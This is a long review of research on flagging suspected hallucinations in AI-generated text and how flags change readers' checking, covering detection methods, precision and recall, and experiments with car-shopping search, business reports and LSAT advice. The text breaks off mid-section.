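# Highlighting suspected hallucinations in AI text: effects on how readers check it

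## How suspect text is flagged and how its effect on readers is measured

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, sometimes produce *hallucinations*, which are statements that are false or that the source they should be based on does not support. Hallucinations usually read as smoothly as the correct statements around them, so some software adds a *flag*, such as a red background, an underline or an icon, to the parts of a text that are probably wrong. *Verification* means checking a statement against something outside the AI text, such as a source document or a new search. Researchers have tested, in settings ranging from web search to translation, whether flags lead people to verify the right statements and catch more errors.

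Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, give a one-sentence AI answer as an example:

> Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901.

The year should be 1903. With a flag on it (bold type stands in for colour), the answer becomes:

> Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in **1901**.

Each flag covers one *span*, a continuous stretch of text, from one word to a sentence, that a person can judge and mark by itself. If software scores every word separately, it rates "physicist" as moderately uncertain even though the word is right, because other words could have been used there. A single score for the whole answer, 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, doesn't show which part to check. Scoring by span gives "Polish physicist" 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. Software can show these scores directly or flag the spans with high scores.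 Scores and flags are both *confidence markers*, a term that also covers labels and hedging phrases such as "I am not certain".

### Where flags come from

The *detector* is the program or person that decides which spans to flag. For a program, the signal that takes the least computation is *token probability*. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, then picking one. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues used these probabilities to colour car measurements in an AI search tool. A number turned red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For a figure such as 47.2, only the probability of "47" counted. This probability measures how expected the number was after the words before it, not whether the number is true.

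A second method asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and compares the answers. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 extra answers per question. For each claim in the original answer, they calculated the share of extra answers that contradicted it, counting only those that addressed it. If the answers give different years for Curie's prize, such as 1901, 1903 and 1911, the date is suspect. This measure of a claim's stability is less sensitive to wording than token probability, but it requires many times more computation.

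Neither method works on an error that the model repeats with confidence. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "1901", the token probability is high and the 20 extra answers also contain 1901. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and science questions to four models, drew 15 extra answers to each question, and separated the errors that came back every time from those that varied. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance level. Comparing repeated answers scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on those that did not. Token probability scored between 0.65 and 0.86 on the errors that varied, and between 0.46 and 0.63 on the others.

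*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer to a financial question in all eight repetitions. These errors made up 5% of all answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 19% from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three, with about 30% of its answers wrong, so comparing repeated answers would have missed nearly two thirds of its errors. All three models are small, but Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors stayed about as frequent, or rose slightly, as models grew to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while other errors became much rarer. They also found that different models seldom make the same mistake, and that a detector did better when it also drew on a second model.

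Suspect text can be flagged by comparing it with a source document, which doesn't rely on the confidence of the model that wrote the text. In an example from *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), a summary describes a law as covering employers with "twenty or more employees", while the source has "four to fifteen". Anyone with both texts can find the discrepancy. The method needs a correct source, because it checks only whether the source supports the text.

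A language model checking a text against its source can also miss unsupported details that are true. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models from 2024 to list every statement in a summary that its source did not support. The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, for instance by swapping London for another British city, the check caught 88.1% of the false details. The models were probably checking partly against what they had learned in training.

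Developers can also train a detector on texts in which someone has already marked the errors. Some trained detectors compare the text with a source. Others, including the one Zhang and colleagues built, read the internal activity of the model that wrote the text. Their detector is fast because it learns to predict from a single answer how much 20 repeated answers would disagree. Like a comparison of the repeated answers themselves, it misses errors that the model repeats, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, discarding the fifth of spans that it rated most suspect reduced the share that human judges found wrong from 18.6% to 10.5% in one sample, compared with 15.2% for a measure based on token probabilities.

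The labels for training and testing detectors usually come from human annotators, who can also do the detecting. Annotators can miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged free of errors, using a language model to propose possible errors for people to review, and found errors in 128 of them. Annotators who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about which words to mark. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations of the same answers, and in 22.3% of the pairs one person's marks lay inside the other's.

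### False alarms and missed errors

Suppose an AI report has 100 sentences, 10 of them wrong, and a detector flags 14.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 83 | 86 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of a text's 100 sentences are wrong, and a detector flags 14 sentences, including seven of the wrong ones. The seven flags on correct sentences are *false alarms*, and the three wrong sentences without a flag are *missed errors*. *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, here 7 of 14, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of wrong sentences that are flagged, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Raising one usually lowers the other. A detector that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, and it would not help readers choose what to check. Even this mediocre detector saves work, because a reader who checks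 the 14 flagged sentences can find seven errors, while 14 sentences picked at random would contain one or two. Three errors remain among the 86 unflagged sentences, about one in 29.

Current detectors are often no better than the one in the table. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 human-annotated texts, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The detector in the table would get 0.58. The best F1 in the test was 0.52 for marking the right words and about 0.7 for marking the right sentences. The sentence score came from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model instructed to compare each text with its evidence. Its sentence flags had 58% precision and 77% recall on texts written from structured data, but 55% precision and 47% recall on a set of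 summaries by modern language models.

Trained detectors did very well on material similar to their training data and badly on other material. One reached 87% word-level precision and recall on questions from the collection that supplied its training data, but only 34% precision and 46% recall on open-ended questions from another collection.

These scores probably understate what is possible, because GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model available in late 2026 and the annotations are noisy. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the annotated spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it classified 64% of them as labeling mistakes.

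Detectors can look much better in experiments with readers. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check 605 sentences about fictional companies. It flagged all 104 wrong sentences and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, a precision of 85% and a recall of 100%. But the experimenters had inserted the errors, and GPT-5 had also generated the text. I would not expect it to do as well on errors that occur naturally.

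Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov show that the same set of flags can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test counts characters, words, names or whole sentences.

### What the experiments measure

The effect of flags depends on how readers respond to them as well as on the detector's accuracy. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output, and some experiments express it as ratios.

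Three readers of the 100-sentence report might respond to the flags differently. The first ignores them and accepts everything, which is over-reliance on the ten wrong sentences. The second deletes all 14 flagged sentences without reading them, which removes seven errors but is under-reliance on the seven correct sentences. The third checks each flagged sentence against a good source, deletes the seven wrong ones and keeps the rest. The second and third readers both leave in the three errors in the unflagged text, and whether people think to look there is a separate question.

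The most direct outcome is the number of *errors caught*. The second and third readers each caught seven, although only one of them checked anything, so a study also has to count the correct statements that people reject. The number of errors caught also depends on the detector, because readers can't catch an error by following flags if the detector missed it.

Other studies record the *decisions* people make with the AI text. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, which did not flag any text, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine to choose between pairs of cars, where each choice had a correct answer. The accuracy of decisions is close to what matters in practice, but a correct choice can be luck, and it does not show whether the person verified anything.

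To measure how readers check a text, researchers track behaviour such as opening sources and running follow-up searches. Kamei and colleagues logged each click on a button that opened the reference documents. They point out that a click shows that someone opened a document, but not whether they read or used it. Follow-up searches are a little more informative. In the car experiment, no one who had received a wrong measurement from the AI tool asked for that measurement again.

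*Time* is measured because checking slows readers down. People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, against 3.4 with the search engine. The tool saved time on routine comparisons without making choices unreliable, as both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. In the last comparison, the tool tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, and people who answered quickly often chose incorrectly.

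Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for a task. They separated three stages of use, which are skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and finally reliance. They classified all 18 studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. So when a flag changes what people decide, researchers often have to infer that checking was the reason.

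Nearly every study also asks people for their opinions, such as how reliable the tool seemed or how much they trust it. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. Flags make trust ratings even harder to interpret, because a good flag should lower the reader's confidence in the flagged sentence but may raise their confidence in the tool for pointing it out. A single rating mixes the two, so it can rise, fall or stay the same while checking improves.

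The car experiment shows that reliability ratings can fail to reflect a tool's errors. On the last comparison, 47% of the people with the AI tool chose correctly, against 93% of those with the search engine, yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results almost identically. The AI group's ratings were understandable, since the tool had done well on the four earlier comparisons. Ratings of usefulness have a similar problem. The 12 participants in the study by Kamei and colleagues tended to rank a display higher the more information it gave about each flag, but adding written explanations to coloured flags did not measurably improve their answers.

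*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which people who got no feedback gave ratings that reflected the quality of their advisers to some degree but did not adjust their reliance to that quality at all. Ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that these people were more cautious about relying on worse advisers.

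## Red and green numbers in a car-shopping search

In one car-shopping task, colouring doubtful numbers red roughly doubled the share of people who chose the right car. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of this test and the earlier experiment that prompted it. The result is good evidence that people respond to flags, but it is less certain how much flags would help in other tools, because the researchers set up theirs so that a second search usually corrected the error.

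### How the error got through without flags

Participants imagined that they ran an urban delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs. The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length when all the seats behind the driver were folded down. The first experiment had 90 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each used either the AI tool or a search engine to make five such choices, with up to ten searches for each choice. The AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had no memory of earlier queries and always gave the same answer to the same query.

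The fifth choice was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up, but the task called for the measurement with the seats folded. That error can change which car looks better. Suppose two cars are both 16 feet long, and with the seats folded one holds 90 cubic feet and the other 63. The first car is the right choice, with 5.6 cubic feet per foot of length against 3.9. If the tool gives the first car's seats-up figure of 45, that car's ratio drops to 2.8 and the second car looks better.

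This error explains why people with the AI tool chose correctly only about half as often here as people with the search engine. The search logs show how closely the 51 people in the AI group followed the tool. Of the 30 who made a single query, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, while seven got a right answer and chose the right car. Another ten made two queries, and their choices also depended on whether the answers were accurate; six chose correctly and four did not. The remaining 11 made at least four queries, received only correct answers and all chose correctly. The wording of the query mattered, though participants had no way of knowing that it would. Most of the 23 had pasted the question from the instructions into the tool, whereas the seven had tended to rewrite it in their own words.

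An attentive reader could have noticed the error, since the cargo space was oddly small for a large SUV. Spatharioti and colleagues had also instructed the tool to show its work, because they found while designing the study that this helped people spot inconsistent figures and learn the normal range. Showing the work was not enough on this choice, but the AI group still rated their search experience at an average of 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the search-engine group.

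The AI tool also changed what people asked. In Bing search records for 25 popular SUVs, only about 0.4% of queries named two cars. People with the AI tool often asked for the whole comparison at once, so they received a verdict along with the figures. This saves time but gives them fewer chances to notice a wrong figure.

### Colouring the numbers

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 120 people an AI search tool and randomly assigned each person to one of three displays. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if their token probability was 50% or less. The third saw the same red numbers, with all other measurements in green. For a number below 1, such as a ratio of 0.248, the rule used the probability of the digits after the decimal point. The researchers had found schemes with more colours less effective in pilot tests.

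The same query produced the same text in every group, so the displays differed only in colour. The tool ran on GPT-3, an older model than the one in the first experiment, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5 at the time. Each person made two easy choices and then a hard one involving the 4Runner.

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice on the hard task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
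| Average queries per easy task | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average queries on the hard task | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reliability rating (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Search experience rating (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Accuracy on the easy tasks was high in all three groups. On the hard task, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with red only than with plain text, and 32 points higher with both colours. Each group had only about 40 people, so both gains have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than measured.

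The gain came largely from follow-up queries. The researchers looked at people whose first query asked for the complete comparison. In the plain-text group, only two of these 19 people made a meaningful follow-up query in the second task, where the first answer was right, and only two did in the third, where it was wrong. In the two groups with colours, five of 24 followed up in the second task and 15 of 31 in the third, where the implausible number was in red. In the first experiment, an implausible number had not led anyone to ask again.

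These counts are small, include only people who happened to phrase their first query in a certain way, and explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If the 31 people had followed up as rarely as the plain-text group, about three would have done so instead of 15. Twelve extra corrections among some 80 people would raise accuracy by 15 points, about half of the observed gain. The rest must come from people who began with narrower questions, such as the cargo space of one car. The published counts don't show what those people did after seeing red numbers, though the average number of queries on the hard task rose for the coloured groups as a whole.

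Even with flags, sixteen of the 31 people made no meaningful follow-up, and more than 40% of all participants with coloured numbers chose the wrong car. Some may have overlooked the red or not known what to do about it. Others may have wanted to finish quickly, since the pay was a flat $5 with no bonus for right answers. Spatharioti and colleagues concede that some participants may have put in little effort or thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer. They argue that random assignment spread such people evenly across the groups, so the differences between displays should still be valid. That protects the comparison within the experiment, but the size of the gain could still depend on motivation. People with money at stake might check more without any flags, which would leave less room for flags to help, but they might also take the flags more seriously.

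The extra checking made people with coloured numbers slower on the hard task than people with plain text, and those with both colours were also slightly slower on the easy tasks. The researchers' summary that highlighting improved accuracy "without affecting other outcomes" therefore fits the ratings better than the time taken or the number of queries.

No difference in the ratings reached statistical significance, but all four averages from the coloured groups were lower than the plain-text averages, and two of the four differences came close to the usual threshold. A larger experiment might have found that colours make a tool slightly less pleasant to use or seem slightly less reliable. The plain-text group gave the highest ratings for both reliability and experience, although about three quarters of its members chose the wrong car on the hard task. In written comments, people with coloured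 numbers said they valued the confidence information, but they were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The colours seem to have made them think about whether they could check the figures.

People value a tool less when they can see its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The car shoppers never learned which answers were wrong, so errors they hadn't noticed could not lower their opinion of the tool.

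### Red alone or red with green

The car study was too small to show whether green marks help. The two groups that saw coloured marks differed in accuracy by five points, or about two people, with a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. People who saw both colours made more queries on the hard task and rated the tool as slightly more reliable, but these differences are also small for groups of this size.

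A much larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found a difference in trust. It showed 817 people AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, taxes and gun control. The researchers had coloured statements themselves, green for those with valid references and orange for those that conflicted with other evidence online. For each answer, they randomly assigned people to see both colours or only orange. Coloured answers lowered trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale compared with uncoloured ones, and the drop was larger with orange alone. The green marks apparently offset part of the doubt that the orange ones raised. Reliability ratings in the car study showed a similar pattern, at 3.8 for red alone and 4.0 for red and green together.

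In Li and Aral's experiment, people shown coloured answers clicked less and spent less time than people shown uncoloured ones, whereas the car shoppers searched more and took longer. The different tasks probably explain much of this contrast. Li and Aral asked people to rate each answer and say whether they would share it, and removed the reference links from both the coloured and the uncoloured answers. A reader who doubted an orange statement had no source to open and no decision that depended on it, and could give a lower rating and move on. The car shoppers had to pick a car and had a search box next to the doubtful number.

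### How the set-up favoured the flags

In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements of the cars, hidden from the participants, before every query except the first one in the hard task. The model had to answer that query from what it had learned in training.

On the easy tasks, the model could therefore copy correct figures from its instructions, and it usually gave them a high probability. Participants saw few false alarms as a result, so a red number was still unusual when they reached the hard task. On that task, the first answer often contained a wrong figure with a low probability, which the rule turned red. If the participant asked again, the correct measurements were back in the model's instructions and the second answer was usually right.

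This was a sensible way to find out whether people notice a flag and act on it, which was the researchers' main question. It is a poor guide to how much flags would help with an ordinary AI tool, because the detector was unusually reliable on the one error that mattered and checking was unusually easy. Asking the same model again is normally weak verification, since models can repeat their errors, but here a follow-up query worked almost as well as checking the manufacturer's specifications.

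If the model had given the wrong cargo space a probability above 50%, the rule would have missed the error. The red-only display would then have shown the number in plain text, and the best available estimate of how people would have done is the plain-text result, 26% right. The display with both colours would have shown the wrong number in green. The experiment did not test this case, but people would probably be no more likely to question a wrong number in green than one in plain text, and perhaps less likely. The two displays tied when the flags were right, but that does not show that they are equally safe when the flags are wrong.

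By a rough calculation, accuracy would be about 40% instead of 53% if a detector flagged only half of such errors, and people treated flagged errors as the red-only group did and unflagged ones as the plain-text group did. If a follow-up query also corrected the error only half as often as it did here, accuracy would be about 33%, just seven points above plain text.

### Whether token probability would catch such errors

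Three of the four researchers later examined token probability on similar questions. In *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for the cargo space of a real SUV, without saying whether the seats were up or down; the cargo space of a car that does not exist; delivery times between two places; and the length of a well-documented car. They concluded that the probability of the number in the answer "showed limited promise" as a signal. They suggest that training models on human preferences may have weakened the link between probability and correctness.

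The cargo-space question shows how a 50% threshold can fail. Suppose a model gives the seats-up figure a probability of 60% and the seats-down figure 40%. It will usually write the seats-up figure, and the rule will not flag it, even though the seats-down figure was a strong alternative. Examining several candidate numbers can reveal the alternative. Prabhudesai and colleagues examined the five most probable numbers and saw two prominent peaks in about half of the cases where the question didn't specify the position of the seats. For the invented car, the probabilities were low and evenly spread, and for the well-documented length there was one sharp peak. Drawing 25 separate answers gave similar patterns and showed the two peaks more consistently. They did not measure precision or recall for these patterns or test them on readers.

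GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also very old by the standards of late 2026. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that accuracy has improved but remains below 100%, and that chatbots still encourage people to assume polished answers are correct. A current model might well get the 4Runner right. The readers' behaviour is more likely than the error rate to be similar with newer models, since the plain-text group gave little sign of checking and nothing in the display prompted them to. Many AI search tools now consult web pages and link to them, which neither version of the car tool did. A person who sees a red number in such a tool can open the manufacturer's page instead of asking the same model again, although that takes more effort than typing a second query.

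## Flagged errors and omissions in business reports

A business report is harder to check than the car-shopping task, where one wrong number decided the outcome and a second search usually corrected it. Errors can be anywhere in a report, and important facts can be missing. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested flags on such reports, with Accenture research staff as participants. Participants with flagged drafts missed fewer errors than those with plain drafts and detected about three times as many omissions.

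Renée Richardson Gosline, Yunhao Zhang, Haiwen Li and colleagues described the experiment in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024). The article is short, written for managers, and omits several figures needed to judge the result. Four of its seven authors worked at Accenture, which had developed the tool.

### Three colours and three groups

Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's responsible AI chief and one of those four, puts the number of participants at 140 in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar task that typically takes one to two hours without AI. They received ChatGPT drafts and the prompts used to produce them, and could use as much of the drafts as they liked and consult any sources. This is much closer to ordinary work than being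 paid a flat fee to choose between two SUVs.

The marks came in three colours:

- Purple text matched terms in the prompt, in internal databases and in public sources.
- Orange text was possibly untrue, and the writer was supposed to consider removing or replacing it.
- Blue text, listed below the draft, was material from the prompt that the draft had left out.

Suppose a prompt asks for a profile of an invented company, Northfield Foods, including its main competitors, and ChatGPT writes:

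> Northfield Foods, founded in 1987, had revenue of $4.2 billion last year and operates in nine countries.

The year turns purple because it matches a database, and the revenue turns orange because it conflicts with the company's accounts. A blue note under the draft lists the main competitors as missing. "Nine countries" stays uncoloured because the tool has neither confirmed it nor found a reason to doubt it.

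The researchers randomly assigned each person to see all three colours, only orange and blue, or no colours. They told participants that the colours came from a hypothetical tool that Accenture might build. Such a tool would ideally check every draft automatically against trusted sources, but in the experiment algorithms and people together chose what to mark. The researchers do not report the precision or recall of these marks. Because people helped choose them, the marks were probably more accurate than those of most automatic detectors.

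### What the flags changed

The group without colours missed 31% more errors than the groups with flags in the first summary, and 10% more in the second. These percentages appear to be relative, and the researchers do not give the underlying rates. If people with flags missed 10 of every 100 errors in the first summary, those without flags would have missed about 13, or three more. If people with flags missed 60, those without would have missed about 79, or 19 more.

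It isn't clear why the gain was smaller in the second summary. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than the plain-draft group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, so they had apparently not learned to ignore the colours, although Gosline said in UNSW BusinessThink's interview *In praise of friction* that people quickly get used to such interruptions. The second draft may have contained errors that were easier to spot without help, or the plain-draft group may have become more careful with practice.

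The figures for omissions and time are more detailed.

| | No colours | Orange and blue | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | (baseline) | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | (baseline) | not significant | 61% |

The gains in omissions found, 31 and 37 points, are too large to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 47 people, and the margin of error for comparing two of them would be at most about 20 points. That maximum assumes that each person found either all the omissions or none, which would make chance differences largest. The six-point gap between the two groups with flags could easily be due to chance.

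Orange and blue marks may still have added some writing time, though probably less than all three colours did. The difference was not significant, which means that the researchers could not distinguish it from chance, and they do not give its size. Writing times vary a lot from person to person. If their standard deviation was 60% of the average, a difference of up to about 24% would not have been significant with groups of this size.

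The researchers also don't say how many correct statements people removed, so some of the improvement may have come from people deleting passages highlighted in orange without checking them.

### Why marking confirmed text could cost time

The two groups with flags differed only in the purple, so it probably caused most of the extra time. The purple didn't help people find more omissions. The researchers give one combined comparison for both groups, so it is unknown whether the purple helped people find more false statements.

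Purple text should contain few errors, so checking it yields few corrections. People might still have good reason to check it, because a purple mark shows that a term matches a source, which doesn't make the sentence around it true. For example, "1987" might match the database only because Northfield Foods opened its first foreign office that year, so a careful writer would look it up. Purple also changes how people read uncoloured text. In a draft with only orange and blue, "nine countries" looks like most of the other text, but next to purple it looks like something the tool failed to confirm, so people could end up checking it as well. And when much of a page is coloured, the orange passages stand out less and take longer to find.

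The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The car study slightly supports the general idea, since shoppers who saw green numbers as well as red ones were a little slower even on the easy choices. On this evidence, the orange and blue version looks like the better of the two designs for a company to choose, unless purple helped people find unflagged errors.

### Omissions have no span to colour

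A flag normally covers the words that may be wrong. If a draft leaves out the company's competitors, there are no wrong words to cover, and every sentence may still be true. To find the omission, a detector has to compare the draft with something that shows what it should contain. Here that was the prompt, and the blue list showed each omission on the page.

People who saw no colours also had the prompts, so they could have found every omission by comparing prompt and draft, but they detected only 17%. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, call this difficulty in noticing missing information *omission neglect* and describe it as surprisingly hard to overcome.

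Flags seem to have helped more with omissions than with false statements. The plain-draft group missed about 60% more omissions than the group with all three colours, and about 80% more than the group with orange and blue. One reason may be that a blue note can contain the words the draft left out, whereas an orange mark on "$4.2 billion" leaves the writer to find the right figure.

Even so, people with blue notes missed about half of the omissions. Some may not have read below the draft, and others may have read the note but decided the fact did not belong in a short summary. If the researchers counted an omission as detected only when the missing material appeared in the final text, those decisions would count as failures.

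The prompt was also unusually easy to check against, because it was short and its writer had already decided what mattered. But checking against the prompt can't catch anything the writer forgot to ask for. If the prompt did not mention a pending lawsuit against Northfield Foods, a blue list based on the prompt would omit it too.

Without such a list, the detector must judge which facts are important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI summaries of hospital stays. It cites a review of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five hallucinations. The program it describes learned from past admissions which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include in a summary. For a new patient, the program ranks all the sentences in the notes, uses a language model to check whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and flags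 any that are missing.

Two clinicians reviewed 250 of these flags. At least one confirmed a clinically meaningful omission in 56% of cases, but both did so in only 28%, so the precision of an omission flag depends heavily on who judges it. Lin and colleagues did not measure recall, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to do so.

Another method tests one fact at a time. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change a fact in the source, for instance from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and leave the summary as it is. They then measure how much the change lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The drop should be larger if the summary includes the fact than if it omits it. With up to three altered versions of each fact, the method had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5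 is chance. But the probability also changed when the wording was altered without changing the meaning. After a correction for this, a simpler version with one alteration per fact scored only 0.59 to 0.62. A person or another program must also choose the facts to test.

Language models have had a similar difficulty noticing gaps. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The best model, from early 2025 and long since overtaken, had an average F1 of 0.71. When the researchers instead inserted extra lines into poems, all three models they tested found nearly every one. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the missing lines by 35.7% on average. The blue list may have helped people similarly, although the causes probably differ between people and models.

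### The planted errors

The researchers also planted some errors without flags, such as a wrong number of countries in the uncoloured part of the Northfield draft. They wanted to see when the colours led people to find more errors. But they do not report the results for the unflagged errors separately, or say whether the 31% and 10% include them.

If those totals include the planted errors, very different results could produce the same totals. Suppose a draft has eight flagged errors and two planted in plain text, and people without colours miss half of each kind, five in all. If that is 31% more than the other groups missed, people with flags missed 3.8 on average. They might have missed 2.8 flagged errors and one planted error, in which case the flags did no harm to the checking of plain text. Or they might have missed two flagged errors and 1.8 planted ones, in which case the flags nearly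 doubled the misses in plain text. This second result would be expected if readers assumed that plain text had already been checked (the *implied truth effect*).

No working paper or later publication appears to give the separate figures. The summary of Gosline's research in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference* (2026) still directs readers to the 2024 article.

These figures would also help to explain why the flags worked. The researchers call the colours "friction" and proposed that interrupting people would make them think more deliberately about the whole text. A simpler explanation is that the flags only show people where to look. In that case, the gain should be limited to the flagged errors and the listed omissions, whereas more careful reading overall should also have led people to catch more of the planted errors.

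The published results fit the simpler explanation somewhat better. People with orange and blue detected at least as many omissions as people with all three colours, although they spent less extra time. Making corrections more work can also lead people to accept more mistakes in AI suggestions, as Eckman found in *Bias in the Loop*, a study with Jacob Beck, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter.

Gosline's later work, however, is evidence that a prompt can help without pointing to a particular error. In field experiments with Commonwealth Bank of Australia, her team asked people to explain why they were following an AI recommendation before they acted on it. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, this reduced uncritical reliance and improved accuracy without adding much time. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the effect of the coloured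 highlights.

### What people kept and what they said

The final summaries remained 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts, by an automatic measure of text similarity. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. When writers reuse most of a draft, an error they don't notice has a good chance of reaching the final text. But similarity is a poor measure of how well people checked, because a writer could fix every error in a draft while keeping most of its words. Correcting "$4.2 billion", for example, changes a single number. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes the result as people anchoring to AI recommendations "60% to 80% of the time", but the experiment measured how much text people kept, not how often they followed advice.

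The colours had no significant effect on people's stated trust in language models or willingness to use them. This is mildly good news for companies that worry about discouraging employees from using the models, though with about 47 people per group, the study could not rule out a small change.

People in all three groups also gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. Gosline sees this as a sign of overconfidence, and points out in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that people benefited from the marks but were no more likely to report that the marks had made them more accurate.

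That conclusion goes beyond the published evidence. To show overconfidence, the researchers would have to compare how many errors people thought they had caught with how many they had caught. The question about awareness was about types of errors. A writer who sees an orange mark on a revenue figure learns where one error may be, but not much about errors in general. People who saw flags could therefore have caught more errors and still answered accurately that they had learned no more than anyone else.

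## Flagged words compared with general warnings

The business-report experiment did not settle whether flags make people read more carefully or only show them where to look. A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", can only make people read more carefully, because it doesn't point to particular words. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared flagged words with a general warning on hard questions that people had to answer without outside help. Flagged words made people less willing to follow AI advice, apparently whether it was right or wrong. A one-sentence disclaimer seemed to help people tell right advice from wrong on only one of the two tasks, and the evidence for this is weak.

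### Law-school questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Good answers earned a small bonus both times. The researchers prepared the advice beforehand and picked it at random, so that about half of the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong.

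Each person saw one of four versions of the advice:

- Plain advice gave a recommendation and an explanation.
- The disclaimer version added a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- The flagged version coloured words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The implied version gave the argument without the answer, so people had to work out what the AI was recommending.

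The researchers flagged words by log probability, the natural logarithm of the token probability. They colored words below −1 (a probability of about 37%) red and words between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%) pink. In a note on each page, they told readers that red meant uncertain and pink meant slightly uncertain, but not how they had measured uncertainty. They chose the thresholds to flag some of the text without crowding the page, and they removed flags from articles such as "the". They do not report the flags' precision or recall.

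### Three ratios

If the advice matches a person's first answer, sticking with that answer shows nothing about reliance. The researchers therefore counted only cases where the two differed, which left 87% of the answers to the reasoning questions. From these they calculated three ratios:

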